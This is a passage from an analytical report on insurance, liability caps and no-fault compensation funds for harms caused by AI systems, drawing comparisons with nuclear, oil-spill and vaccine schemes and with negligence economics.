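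Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that many businesses have lost insurance cover for AI without noticing. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that assesses AI risk for insurers, said that most businesses had not bought AI-specific policies, though her company would benefit if more did. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found uneven cover when they compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers expressly cover some threats, cover others without naming them, exclude others, and treat the rest as beyond what private insurance can normally handle.

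Even a business with several policies may have trouble finding the right one. In September, the insurer AXA XL described four AI scenarios: a payment fraud using a faked voice or face, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. Each involves different policies, but AXA XL did not specify which ones, according to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026).

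Some insurers, including Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb, offer specialist AI insurance, but the cover is narrow. Testudo, a start-up, wants to enter the market early. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5 percent of the policy limit, or $500,000 on a $20 million policy. Mosaic insures some AI-enhanced software but not large language models, because it considers their outputs too unpredictable. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread incidents at the same time. Under such a policy, a deployer in the example could claim if the agent failed only for that deployer, but not if it failed for all 100. Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI losses may become more correlated.

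Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Under negligence law nobody owes the outsiders anything, so a deployer's liability insurer would pay them nothing even if the policy expressly covered AI. The deployer and the outsiders could each insure their own records against loss, but an outsider has no particular reason to expect the loss. Liability insurance therefore helps victims of residual loss only if the law makes somebody strictly liable.

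### How Americans insure nuclear power

In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under it, plant owners bought $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced the government's promise with contributions from the industry, at least for large reactors.

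The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe the present system. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.) It works like this:

1. The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. A single pool of insurers provides it.
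2. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme contribute equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This raises about $15 billion.
3. If that isn't enough, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing beyond that amount. Congress would consider whether to provide more, but the act does not specify a source of money.

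Owners pay the large contributions only after an accident, so the scheme doesn't have to build up a $15 billion fund. The drawback is that collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years, because owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million of it in any one year. NRC rules require owners to show that they could pay a year's instalment.

The act also channels liability to the owner of the reactor where the accident happened. If a faulty valve caused the accident, the owner's cover pays, even if a victim sues the valve maker. Victims do not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake, and suppliers do not each have to buy nuclear insurance. Many other countries go further and allow claims only against the operator. After a severe release of radiation, American owners must give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that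 they were careful. The American Nuclear Society says a single federal court hears all the claims, which speeds up payment.

The largest test of US nuclear insurance so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They also paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. They spent about $71 million in all, including legal costs. This was less than the $140 million they had available, so owners of other reactors did not have to contribute.

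Claims for illness went much less smoothly. The NRC decided that the accident was not severe enough to trigger the waiver of defences. Nearly 2,000 people who blamed it for cancers and other illnesses lost because they could not prove that they had received enough radiation. The last litigation ended in 2003. The system paid quickly for losses that were easy to trace, but it did not make causation easier to prove.

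No American accident has required contributions from the other reactor owners. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, suggests that these contributions might not be enough. It caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, while the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Congress nevertheless extended the act in 2024 by 40 years, until the end of 2065.

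### How shipowners and oil companies share the cost of spills

The international system for oil spills also uses layers, but the oil trade, rather than other shipowners, pays for the outer ones. More than 120 countries belong to the system, but the United States has its own.

A tanker owner is strictly liable for pollution damage, with a few exceptions such as war, and must carry insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo. The owner's liability is limited according to the ship's size, unless the owner caused the damage deliberately or recklessly. If the damage exceeds that limit, or the owner can't pay, victims can claim from an international fund. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year finance the fund, in proportion to the amount they receive. Some countries also belong to a supplementary fund.

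The treaties state the limits in special drawing rights, an international reserve unit worth roughly $1.40:

| Layer | Who finances it | Total available, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability | Shipowner and its insurer | Up to about $125 million for the largest ships |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in all member countries | About $285 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in countries that have joined it | About $1.05 billion |

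The tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled nearly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, polluting about 400 kilometres of the French coast. The limits then in force capped the shipowner's liability at about €13 million, and the fund brought the total available to about €185 million. Claimants filed 7,131 claims for about €389 million. The insurer and the fund paid about €130 million on 5,939 of them, after reducing some claims and rejecting others.

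The fund could not know at the start how much it would owe, so in 2000 it began paying half of each approved claim. It raised the proportion as the total became clearer and reached 100 percent in 2003. It could do so partly because the French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, had agreed to collect their own claims last. This agreement put fishermen and hotel owners ahead of the state without any change to bankruptcy law.

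The treaty generally protects a ship's charterer from claims, but France's highest criminal court held in 2012 that Total had lost this protection by acting recklessly. By then, member countries had raised the limits by about half in 2003 and created the supplementary fund, which began work in 2005. They changed the limits only after a disaster had shown that the old ones were too low for a spill of this kind.

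Shipowners usually get their own layer of cover from a mutual insurer, or club, owned by its customers. British shipowners founded the first such club in 1855, when ordinary insurers would not cover their new liabilities to third parties (Afroze 2026, *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*). Twelve clubs now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million and buy outside insurance that extends cover to $3.1 billion.

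Afroze proposes similar pools for AI in finance, health care and employment. Each would pay claims of up to $50 million itself, share the next $450 million with the other pools, and insure anything larger on the open market. But an AI pool would have to set its first contributions with very little data, whereas ship insurers can inspect a hull and look up many years of accidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) instead proposes a mutual insurer for the companies that build the most advanced models. With their own money at stake, these companies would have reason to enforce safety standards and review one another's incidents.

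### Three layers for the $120 million failure

Suppose a statute makes the developer in the example strictly liable and sets up three layers of cover. The developer's insurance pays the first $20 million. Ten developers, including the one responsible, then contribute up to $8 million each, and the state pays up to $20 million more. Together the layers provide exactly $120 million.

If the loss were ten times larger, the result would depend almost entirely on the state:

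| Millions of dollars | Loss of $120 million | Loss of $1.2 billion, state pays up to $20 million | Loss of $1.2 billion, state pays all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten developers | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| State | 20 | 20 | 1,100 |
| Unpaid | 0 | 1,080 | 0 |
| Victims' payout per dollar | $1 | 10 cents | $1 |

With the state's share fixed, the outsiders would receive $80 million of the $800 million they lost. If the state had promised to cover everything, it would pay 55 times what it paid for the smaller failure.

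Even in years without a failure, the state bears the expected cost of the guarantee. If the $120 million failure has a one-in-four chance of happening each year, the state's $20 million layer costs an average of $5 million a year, which it could recover by charging each developer $500,000 a year. If there were also a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of the $1.2 billion failure, an unlimited guarantee would cost another $11 million a year on average. If that larger failure had not yet happened, a fee based on past failures would be far too low.

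Insurance is useful mainly for rare losses. A policy that pays out $20 million every four years must cost at least $5 million a year, a quarter of the cover. By contrast, the average premium for a one-reactor nuclear site is about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or about 0.2 percent. If an AI agent caused a $20 million loss every four years, most insurers would refuse to cover it or would insist on changes first.

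The developers' layer depends on whether they can pay when asked. The developer that caused the failure has $60 million in assets and $60 million in other debts, so it may be bankrupt when payment is due. If it paid nothing, the layers would be $8 million short. A letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay for the developer, would prevent this shortfall. The developers might also want to pay in instalments, as reactor owners can. At the reactor owners' pace, the ten developers would provide only about $12.5 million in the first year, and the victims would wait more than six years for the full $80 million.

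An equal charge may also be unfair. An $8 million contribution is a minor expense for a developer with $1 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $30 million. The pool could instead charge according to revenue. The $80 million total would be about 2.7 percent of the industry's $3 billion revenue.

### Should liability have a limit?

The nuclear industry still regards limited liability as a condition for building new American reactors. Supporters of the arrangement argue that it gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) applies this argument to AI. It proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Developers would have to carry insurance, their liability would be capped, and nobody else would be liable to the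 victims.

Trout points out that a company's liability is already limited in practice to what it can pay, so a cap may reduce the developer's incentive to be careful by less than it seems to. In the example, the developer has only $60 million, so under strict liability without a cap, the outsiders recover 16.7 cents per dollar of their losses under the current US bankruptcy order. With a $120 million cap and the three layers behind it, they recover all their losses.

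A government could require the same insurance and contributions without capping the developer's liability, because the cap doesn't provide any of the money. An insurer that sells $20 million of cover will pay no more than that even if the developer owes $1 billion, and the developer would be liable for the rest. Japan and Germany both did this with nuclear power. They required operators to have a fixed amount of cover but didn't limit their liability, and companies built reactors anyway. After Fukushima, the operator remained liable far beyond its cover, although it could pay only because the Japanese state provided financing.

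Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability, which assumes that developers would have to insure everything they might owe. Trout wants premiums to stay affordable because advanced AI may also benefit people who don't pay for it. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them scale back their activity. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the activity is.

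Critics call the American cap on nuclear liability an unjustified subsidy, since reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy vary because nobody knows how likely those accidents are. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while the economists Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated about $2.3 million in 1998. Estimates for AI would probably vary much more.

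The cap may also leave victims with less than they would have recovered from a rich defendant. In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson cap, partly because people got an assured fund and easier claims in return, and because Congress had promised to act if the money ran out. An AI cap without a guaranteed fund would not offer that exchange. A $120 million cap would spare a company worth $10 billion most of the cost of the $1.2 billion failure.

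### When the loss is too large to insure

Weil and colleagues favour compulsory insurance for AI agents and AI-related cyber risks. They argue that many developers are start-ups that could not pay large damages, and that premiums would make them take the risk seriously. An insurer's research company funded the study, and three of its authors worked for that insurer's group, which would benefit from such a rule. Compulsory insurance could amount to a ban if no insurer would sell it. Price-Anderson avoids this by requiring only as much insurance as the market offers.

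Even compulsory insurance would stop somewhere. Weil and colleagues expect the largest AI risks, such as the failure of a system that controls critical infrastructure, to cause damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For losses too large to insure, they suggest considering the punitive damages that Weil has proposed for smaller cases, or near misses. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of damage, and in doing so creates a 0.001 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $5 trillion. The victim could recover the $50,000 plus

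0.00001 × $5 trillion = $50 million

The result depends on a probability that no court can measure well. If the true chance were 0.0001 percent, the right figure would be $5 million.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that developers might find good lawyers a better investment than safety. Trout prefers a compulsory government guarantee, with a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely they are. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the other experts had predicted. A developer's estimate might not count towards its own fee.

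A fee based on a survey of experts would be more sensitive to risk than the fees the government once charged nuclear plants. Those depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. But the survey rewards experts for answering honestly, even if they are wrong, so the fee would be too low if most of them underestimated a danger. Trout also accepts that compensation is useless for a catastrophe that destroys the government along with everyone else.

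Governments have backed other insurance markets. After insurers withdrew from terrorism cover following the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme to share their largest terrorism losses. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, urged Congress to create a similar programme for cyberattacks when it renewed the terrorism programme, which was due to expire in 2027. The terrorism programme also includes an exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, and AI Frontiers published a proposal for a similar exercise on AI disasters. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build a robust American market for AI insurance, so that insurance speeds up AI adoption instead of slowing it.

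Private investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which already help insure against hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. Victims would not have to wait for contributions or depend on the developer's solvency. But the bond needs a precise definition of the disaster, which is easier to write for an earthquake of a given magnitude than for a failure of an AI model.

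State backing is also harder to justify for some uses of AI than for others. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Taxpayers have little reason, for example, to guarantee losses caused by an agent that buys shares for hedge funds, unless the people it might harm would otherwise go uncompensated. In that case, the state could limit its guarantee to third parties and charge the industry for it.

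### Reactors, tankers and AI models

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. The comparison is useful only if an AI pool could find its members, charge them and decide which losses to cover.

It would be fairly easy to find the members that train the most capable models, because few companies can afford to do so and a regulator could identify them by the computing power they use. It would be much harder to find everyone who runs or modifies a model whose weights are free to download. The members would also change quickly, since an AI developer may last only a few years, whereas a reactor stays in one place for decades.

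An industry pool could charge AI companies according to their revenue, computing power or number of requests. All three can be measured, though none is a good measure of danger. The nuclear and oil pools also use crude measures. A company pays the same for a tonne of oil whether it arrives in a new tanker or a rusty one. Crude charges can still raise money to compensate victims, even if they do little to make anyone more careful.

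Causation is the bigger difficulty. Chemists can often match oil on a beach to the tanker it came from, and instruments can detect a release of radiation. An AI pool would depend on agents' logs, as a no-fault fund would. If several models had helped someone carry out a cyberattack, the pool would also have to decide whose failure it was. Even if everyone agreed on the cause, the harm might spread across many countries with different compensation rules.

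These pools also need members who can still pay after the accident. Oil companies can usually keep selling oil after a tanker spill. But after Fukushima, Japan's other nuclear operators had to contribute to a compensation scheme while most or all of their reactors stood idle. If an AI failure were bad enough to make customers or regulators switch off similar models, the other developers would have to pay into the pool just as they lost their income.

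## Proposals for an AI compensation fund

The nuclear and oil schemes each cover one kind of accident, whereas an AI fund would face claims for wrong diagnoses, deleted records, robot collisions and many other harms. Proposals for an AI fund therefore limit what it would cover, for example to unforeseeable harm, injuries from the riskiest systems, or harm from government-supervised tests.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

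Courts usually make people pay only for harm they could have foreseen. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) point out that some AI systems behave in ways nobody could have predicted, which can leave a victim without a claim even under some forms of strict liability. They propose "AI guarantee schemes", modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails.

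Each sector, such as health care or finance, would have its own scheme, run by its existing regulator. A victim would file a claim setting out the grounds for an award. A victim who accepted an award would give up the right to sue. Every AI company in the sector would have to contribute in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Users and taxpayers would not contribute.

The outsiders in the example might not qualify because their harm was foreseeable. A court there could compare the cost of the human check with the loss it would prevent only because somebody could estimate the risk, and the outsiders had no claim because preventing the harm cost too much. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also admit people whose claims are too complex or expensive to litigate, but the outsiders would lose even if they could litigate. A foreseeability test also puts claimants in an awkward position, since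 they would argue in court that the developer should have foreseen the harm and tell the fund that nobody could have.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi would change the negligence test as well. They would add a term U for the economic and social benefit of AI innovation, so that leaving out a precaution is negligent only if

P × L > B + U

Suppose the human check cost $15 million a year and prevented $20 million in expected losses. Leaving it out would be negligent today, but not if U were $10 million. More victims would then have no claim in court, and the fund might not pay them either, because their harm was foreseeable.

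In 2019, Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a crisis big enough to drain an AI fund was a very remote possibility, so they saw no need to collect extra money after a disaster. That assumption is much weaker now that a hundred firms can run the same agent.

### Injuries from high-risk systems

Under a European proposal from 2024, a fund would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised mental injury caused by a "high-risk" AI system. The EU's AI Act applies this term to AI in the safety parts of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and to AI with listed uses, such as hiring. The claimant would have to show that the system caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless or that the system was defective. A list of recognised injuries would speed up decisions. One official would decide simple claims, and three would decide difficult ones.

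The system's provider would finance the fund, because the AI Act already makes the provider responsible for meeting the Act's safety rules. If the provider is outside the EU, the distributor would pay instead. Ordinary liability law would still govern property and financial losses.

This design would compensate a patient hurt by a diagnostic system but not a shopkeeper whose records an AI agent deleted. The revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover business records either, so the shopkeeper would usually have to prove that somebody was at fault. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

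### When a supervised test goes wrong

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product on real customers or in real streets while a regulator supervises and relaxes some of the usual rules. Britain's financial regulator launched the first in 2015. (AI developers also use "sandbox" to mean a sealed computer environment.) Sandboxes matter here because somebody may still get hurt when a firm does exactly what the authorities asked, and the firm can often prove that it did.

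Suppose a start-up wants to test delivery robots on a city's pavements:

1. The firm and the regulator agree on a plan. It allows 50 robots, limits them to walking speed and requires one remote supervisor for every ten.
2. The regulator suspends a rule that would have required a supervisor for each robot, and promises not to fine the firm as long as it follows the plan.
3. The firm follows the plan and sends the regulator its logs every week.
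4. A robot misreads a reflection in a glass door, swerves and breaks a pedestrian's hip.

The pedestrian never agreed to take part. If she sued for negligence, she would normally point to the broken safety rule, but the regulator had suspended it. She could argue that a reasonable firm would have had one supervisor for every five robots, and the firm would reply that the regulator had approved one for every ten. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, argues that relaxed rules weaken negligence claims in this way, because a court may take the exemption as a sign of official approval. Such approval, like compliance with trade custom, is not a complete defence, but few claimants would find it easy to overcome.

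Sandbox rules may not protect the pedestrian, even where they keep firms liable. In Tran's comparison, the EU, British and Saudi sandboxes all leave firms liable for the harm they cause. Utah's does not let a business escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI, but the state is not liable for a participant's actions. Brazil's guide leaves it unclear whether firms, the state or both should pay. The EU's rule only keeps firms liable under existing law. If that law requires negligence and the firm took reasonable care, the pedestrian has no claim under it. Product liability may not help her either, since the robot is still in testing and may not have reached the market.

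Tran therefore proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme for people harmed by sandbox tests or by systems approved through a sandbox. Claimants would have to show that the system harmed them, but not that anyone was at fault. The scheme would work alongside strict liability for firms. Tran does not offer a detailed design and, in a shorter companion paper, leaves open how the state and industry should split the cost and whether the scheme should replace lawsuits or supplement them.

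Tran argues that paying compensation with public money would spare victims the search for fault inside an opaque system, help small firms that could not bear the liability, and make the public more willing to accept experiments. Tran's most persuasive reason is that the state helps create the risk by choosing the test conditions and deciding which protections to suspend.

The state's duty to pay is strongest when a sandbox suspends a rule that would have prevented the accident, as requiring a supervisor for each robot might have done here, because the state has then removed a safeguard. Governments don't usually pay for every accident that follows when they license drivers or approve medicines, but those checks add protection. The case for using taxpayers' money is much weaker if the regulator only gave advice and suspended no rules.

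Tran also warns of "sandbox shopping", in which firms look for the country with the loosest rules. A free public fund could give them another reason to choose a country. Making the firm pay the first part of every claim, say $50,000, would reduce the problem without ruining most start-ups.

Regulatory sandboxes would be a good place to try out a fund. The regulator already knows who is testing what, can require logs before testing starts, and can cap the number of robots to limit losses. The fund would also gather information about what goes wrong. But few people have needed one so far. Tran concedes that the argument is mainly conceptual, that existing liability rules have not been shown to hold back AI, and that they have not produced urgent cases. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened in the companies' own tests, so a sandbox fund would not have covered them.

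### Immunity in exchange for safeguards

Haykel, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares a no-fault fund (a "net") with two alternatives, lawsuits (a "stick") and immunity for developers that accept safeguards such as outside audits (a "carrot").

A no-fault fund would help some users whom negligence law treats harshly, because it could ignore their mistakes. The reporter whose agent bought eggs had logged the agent into a grocery account that held his payment details, and a court might call that careless. Haykel notes that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1 percent at fault generally recovers nothing. In another 33 states, a claimant recovers nothing once their share of the fault reaches about half.

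Legislators have shown more interest in offering developers liability protection as an incentive. In 2025 a California bill proposed giving developers that passed a private audit a defence against injury and property claims. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) described an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit suits over disasters such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could apparently keep its protection. The ARCH Act uses similar thresholds to make developers strictly liable instead.

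Haykel also suggests combining immunity with a fund, as Congress did for vaccines. Developers would get immunity only if they accepted audits and paid into the fund. Another of Haykel's options would block claims by a developer's customers but let third parties sue. Under negligence law, however, those third parties would recover nothing if nobody had been careless.

Other 2026 state bills mention a "fund" or "liability" but don't solve this problem. A Virginia bill would have created a FAIR AI Enforcement Fund, but LegiList's *HB 713* (2026) shows that the money was for government agencies enforcing the law. The bill died in committee in February. The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) would set liability standards for developers and deployers.

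The global proposal, Tran's 2026 outline, covers harm that crosses borders. It lists useful features of older schemes but does not give a specific design.

| Proposal | Who qualifies | What they must show | Who pays | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | People whose claims would fail because the harm was unforeseeable, or would cost too much to litigate | Grounds for an award | AI companies in each sector | Ends on accepting an award |
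| European proposal, 2024 | People injured by high-risk systems, and some relatives | The system caused the injury | Providers, or distributors of foreign systems | Remains for property and money |
| Tran, sandboxes | People harmed by supervised tests or approved systems | The system caused the harm | The state, perhaps with industry | Undecided |
| Tran, global outline | Third parties harmed across borders | Causation, but not fault | Insurers, national funds, then groups of states | Possibly only against one designated company |
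| Haykel | People harmed by AI agents, perhaps starting with unauthorised payments | A loss in a covered category | AI companies | Could remain for severe harm |

### Deciding that an AI system caused the harm

Even a no-fault fund has to decide what caused the loss. Suppose agents from three companies had access to a customer's files, one agent deleted them, and the records don't show which. If all three are equally likely to have done it, each company has a 33 percent chance of being responsible. In an ordinary lawsuit, the customer has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so all three could avoid liability.

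Under the international oil fund's rules, a victim has to prove that the pollution came from one or more ships, but doesn't have to identify the ship. An AI fund could likewise require proof that a covered system did the damage, without requiring the victim to identify which one. It would pay the victim from all the members' contributions and leave the companies to dispute responsibility among themselves. If a company refused to hand over its logs, the fund could presume that its agent was responsible.

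This would not help when it is unclear whether AI was involved at all. A fund that accepts weak evidence will pay for losses that AI did not cause. If AI had caused only 60 percent of the losses the fund paid for, the fund would pay $50 million a year instead of $30 million, and the levy in the example would rise from 1 percent of revenue to about 1.7 percent. Some extra cost may be worth accepting to avoid turning away genuine victims, but contributors would object if the share of mistaken payments kept rising.

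For some harms, no individual could prove a claim. Tran counts disinformation and the loss of privacy among the harms that firms cannot handle alone, and compares them to pollution. A victim of identity theft can submit a claim, but a town whose residents no longer trust the news cannot. A compensation fund should leave harms like the town's to regulators.

### Setting a levy without loss data

Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions to the fund partly on what victims could win in court. There is little evidence of what courts would award for harm caused by AI, and none for harm that courts don't compensate. Haykel proposes that the federal government collect reports of AI incidents to provide the missing evidence.

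The data would become useful sooner for frequent losses than for rare ones. Administrators of a fund that handles 300 small unauthorised payments a year will soon know roughly what they cost. Those running a fund for rare disasters could learn almost nothing for years. If the true chance of failure is one in four each year, there is a 32 percent chance of four years in a row without a failure. If it is one in ten, there is a 66 percent chance. After four such years, the administrators still could not tell which figure was right, though the correct levy in the first case is two and a half times as high as in the second.

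A fund doesn't need an accurate forecast of losses if it can correct its mistakes later. It could start with a modest levy, collect more after a large loss, and pay claimants in instalments as the money arrives. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer collecting in advance, because companies can least afford a bill after a disaster. A fund could do both, using the regular levy for frequent small losses and later contributions for rare large ones.

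If every developer paid the same levy, membership would have to be compulsory. Suppose five safe developers each cause $1 million of expected losses a year and five risky ones each cause $5 million. The total is $30 million, so each developer would pay $3 million. The safe developers would be paying three times their expected losses and would probably leave a voluntary scheme. The risky ones would then have to pay $5 million each. Charging each developer according to its risk would solve the same problem, but nobody has the data to do that yet.

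### Harm from abroad and from free models

A fund in one country can easily fail to reach the company that caused the harm. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model whose weights are free to download. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm may be clearly liable, but the law barely addresses the American company's responsibility. The local firm may also have too little money to pay.

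The simplest solution is for the fund to cover harm based on where it happens and to collect the levy where people use AI. The oil fund does roughly this. It charges companies that receive oil in member countries and covers pollution there, wherever the tanker came from. The European proposal's charge on distributors would work the same way for foreign systems sold through a local company.

Nobody distributes a free model in that sense, and the fund may never find out who modified it. To deal with a similar problem on the roads, EU countries must have a body that pays victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. In Germany, motor insurers finance it. An AI fund could likewise pay people harmed by models whose makers contribute nothing. If such models caused a tenth of the losses, contributors would have to pay about 11 percent more than their own share. They would object, with some justification,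 especially if the free models were also taking their customers.

A global fund could reduce these gaps. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international no-fault programme compensated people injured by vaccines, even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Tran's doubts about using public money to underwrite a private technology also apply to a global fund. The nuclear treaties show the political difficulties. Countries split between the Paris and Vienna Conventions, and China joined neither. Until the late 1980s, an accident under one treaty did not automatically create liability for damage in a country that belonged to the other. An AI treaty without either the United States or China would not cover many of the most capable models, so national funds that protect their own residents look much more achievable.

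### Who should pay the levy

All of the proposals need about the same money for the same harm, and they differ in whom they would ask for it. For the $30 million in the example, the choices look like this:

| Payer | Average cost each year | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers | $3 million each | Few companies to find, and they know the model | Misses many foreign and free models |
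| 100 deployers | $300,000 each | Includes firms that run free models | Many are small, and few can examine the model |
| Three million users | $10 each | A small charge for each person | Users can do little about a hidden flaw |
| Taxpayers | Less than $1 each | The tax system already exists | The charge has no connection with using AI |

Whichever companies pay into the fund will probably pass some of the cost on through higher prices. The choice of payer therefore matters mostly because it affects whether the fund's administrators can find the companies that owe money, whether those companies might go bankrupt, and whether the charge can rise with the risk.

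Users are the least convincing choice to pay into a fund when they can't control how the system behaves, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi leave them out. They do describe the law professor Pearl's plan to compensate victims of driverless-car crashes, under which sellers and buyers would both pay a tax on each car because both benefit from it. That seems reasonable for an expensive machine that its owner chooses to put on the road, but it would be a nuisance for a free chatbot.

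Charging developers for each request their models handle seems the best starting point, with a higher rate for agents that can move money or delete files than for models that draft letters. Deployers could pay the same charge when they run a model whose developer is outside the scheme. That would cover the firm in Southeast Asia, but not a hobbyist running a downloaded model. Taxpayers should pay mainly when the state has suspended a protection, as in the robot test, or when the state itself uses the AI system.

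### Recovering money from a negligent developer

Suppose the fund pays everyone harmed by the agent in the example, and an engineer then reveals that a manager had shelved a test result that would have led to a $10,000 repair. If the developer pays nothing extra, its careful competitors have paid for its negligence. The fund could instead take over the victims' claims and sue the developer, much as the American oil spill fund pursues polluters.

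The fund would be a much stronger opponent than a single outsider. It would have the logs from thousands of claims and could see the same fault in all of them. Unlike a person who has lost $2,000, it could also afford experts. But it would often act too late to recover much. In the developer's bankruptcy, it would get back only $20 million of its $120 million.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that letting no-fault schemes recover money from wrongdoers makes them fairer, but also slower and more expensive, because someone then has to investigate the cause. The fund can pay victims first and investigate afterwards, so that they don't have to wait. It could also choose not to pursue wrongdoers over small losses, since a lawsuit over a $31 grocery order would cost far more than it recovered.

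The harder problem is what recovery would do to a developer's willingness to look for faults. Suppose a solvent developer investigates its agent, finds the flaw, and reasonably decides that the $40 million human check costs too much. After a failure, a court with hindsight might wrongly call that decision negligent. If there were a one-in-five chance of this, the expected cost of knowing about the flaw would be

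¼ × ⅕ × $120 million = $6 million a year

A developer that never looked for problems would have no such document in its files. It would also lose the chance to find a cheap repair, but that repair saves the developer less when a fund pays for the damage.

Dropping recovery altogether would remove this reason for staying ignorant. Tran argues that firms may report risks and incidents more openly if they expect a fair compensation scheme rather than punitive lawsuits. But dropping recovery would also protect the manager who shelved the test result, and it would give developers no positive reason to investigate.

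A better rule would allow the fund to recover in full from a developer that concealed a known danger or skipped tests a reasonable developer would have run. The fund could waive its claim against a developer that reported the flaw before the failure and carried out a plan the regulator had accepted. Some developers would probably report every trivial fault to gain protection, so the regulator would need enough staff to reject bad plans. The protection should end if a developer stopped following its plan.

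American aviation law offers a partial precedent. Lawyers can't use the accident board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a suit for damages, although they can generally use the facts its investigators collected. An AI fund could similarly keep a developer's own analysis of a reported flaw out of recovery suits while still requiring the developer to hand over the logs. The developer would have less to fear from writing down what it thought had gone wrong, and the fund could still prove what the agent had done.

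## How loss sharing affects care and the amount of risky activity

Anyone who expects to pay for a failure has a reason to prevent it. A developer can take more care, for instance by testing its agent for longer. It can also reduce its activity level, which is how much of the risky activity it does, by selling the agent to fewer firms. Negligence and strict liability can produce the same level of care but very different activity levels.

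### Care under the two rules

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the rules by the incentives they create to reduce accident losses. A later survey, Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the mathematics. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The best level of care is the one that minimises

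x + p(x) × h

Suppose the developer in the example already does standard testing, which costs $5 million a year and cuts the expected loss from $50 million to $30 million. Adding the human check would cost another $40 million and cut the expected loss to $10 million. A court applying the negligence rule would require the testing but not the check.

| Millions of dollars a year | Cost of care | Expected loss | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence |
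|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard testing | 5 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Testing and human check | 45 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

Testing alone is the developer's cheapest choice under both rules, and it also has the lowest total cost. The developer therefore acts the same way, but under negligence other people bear the remaining $30 million.

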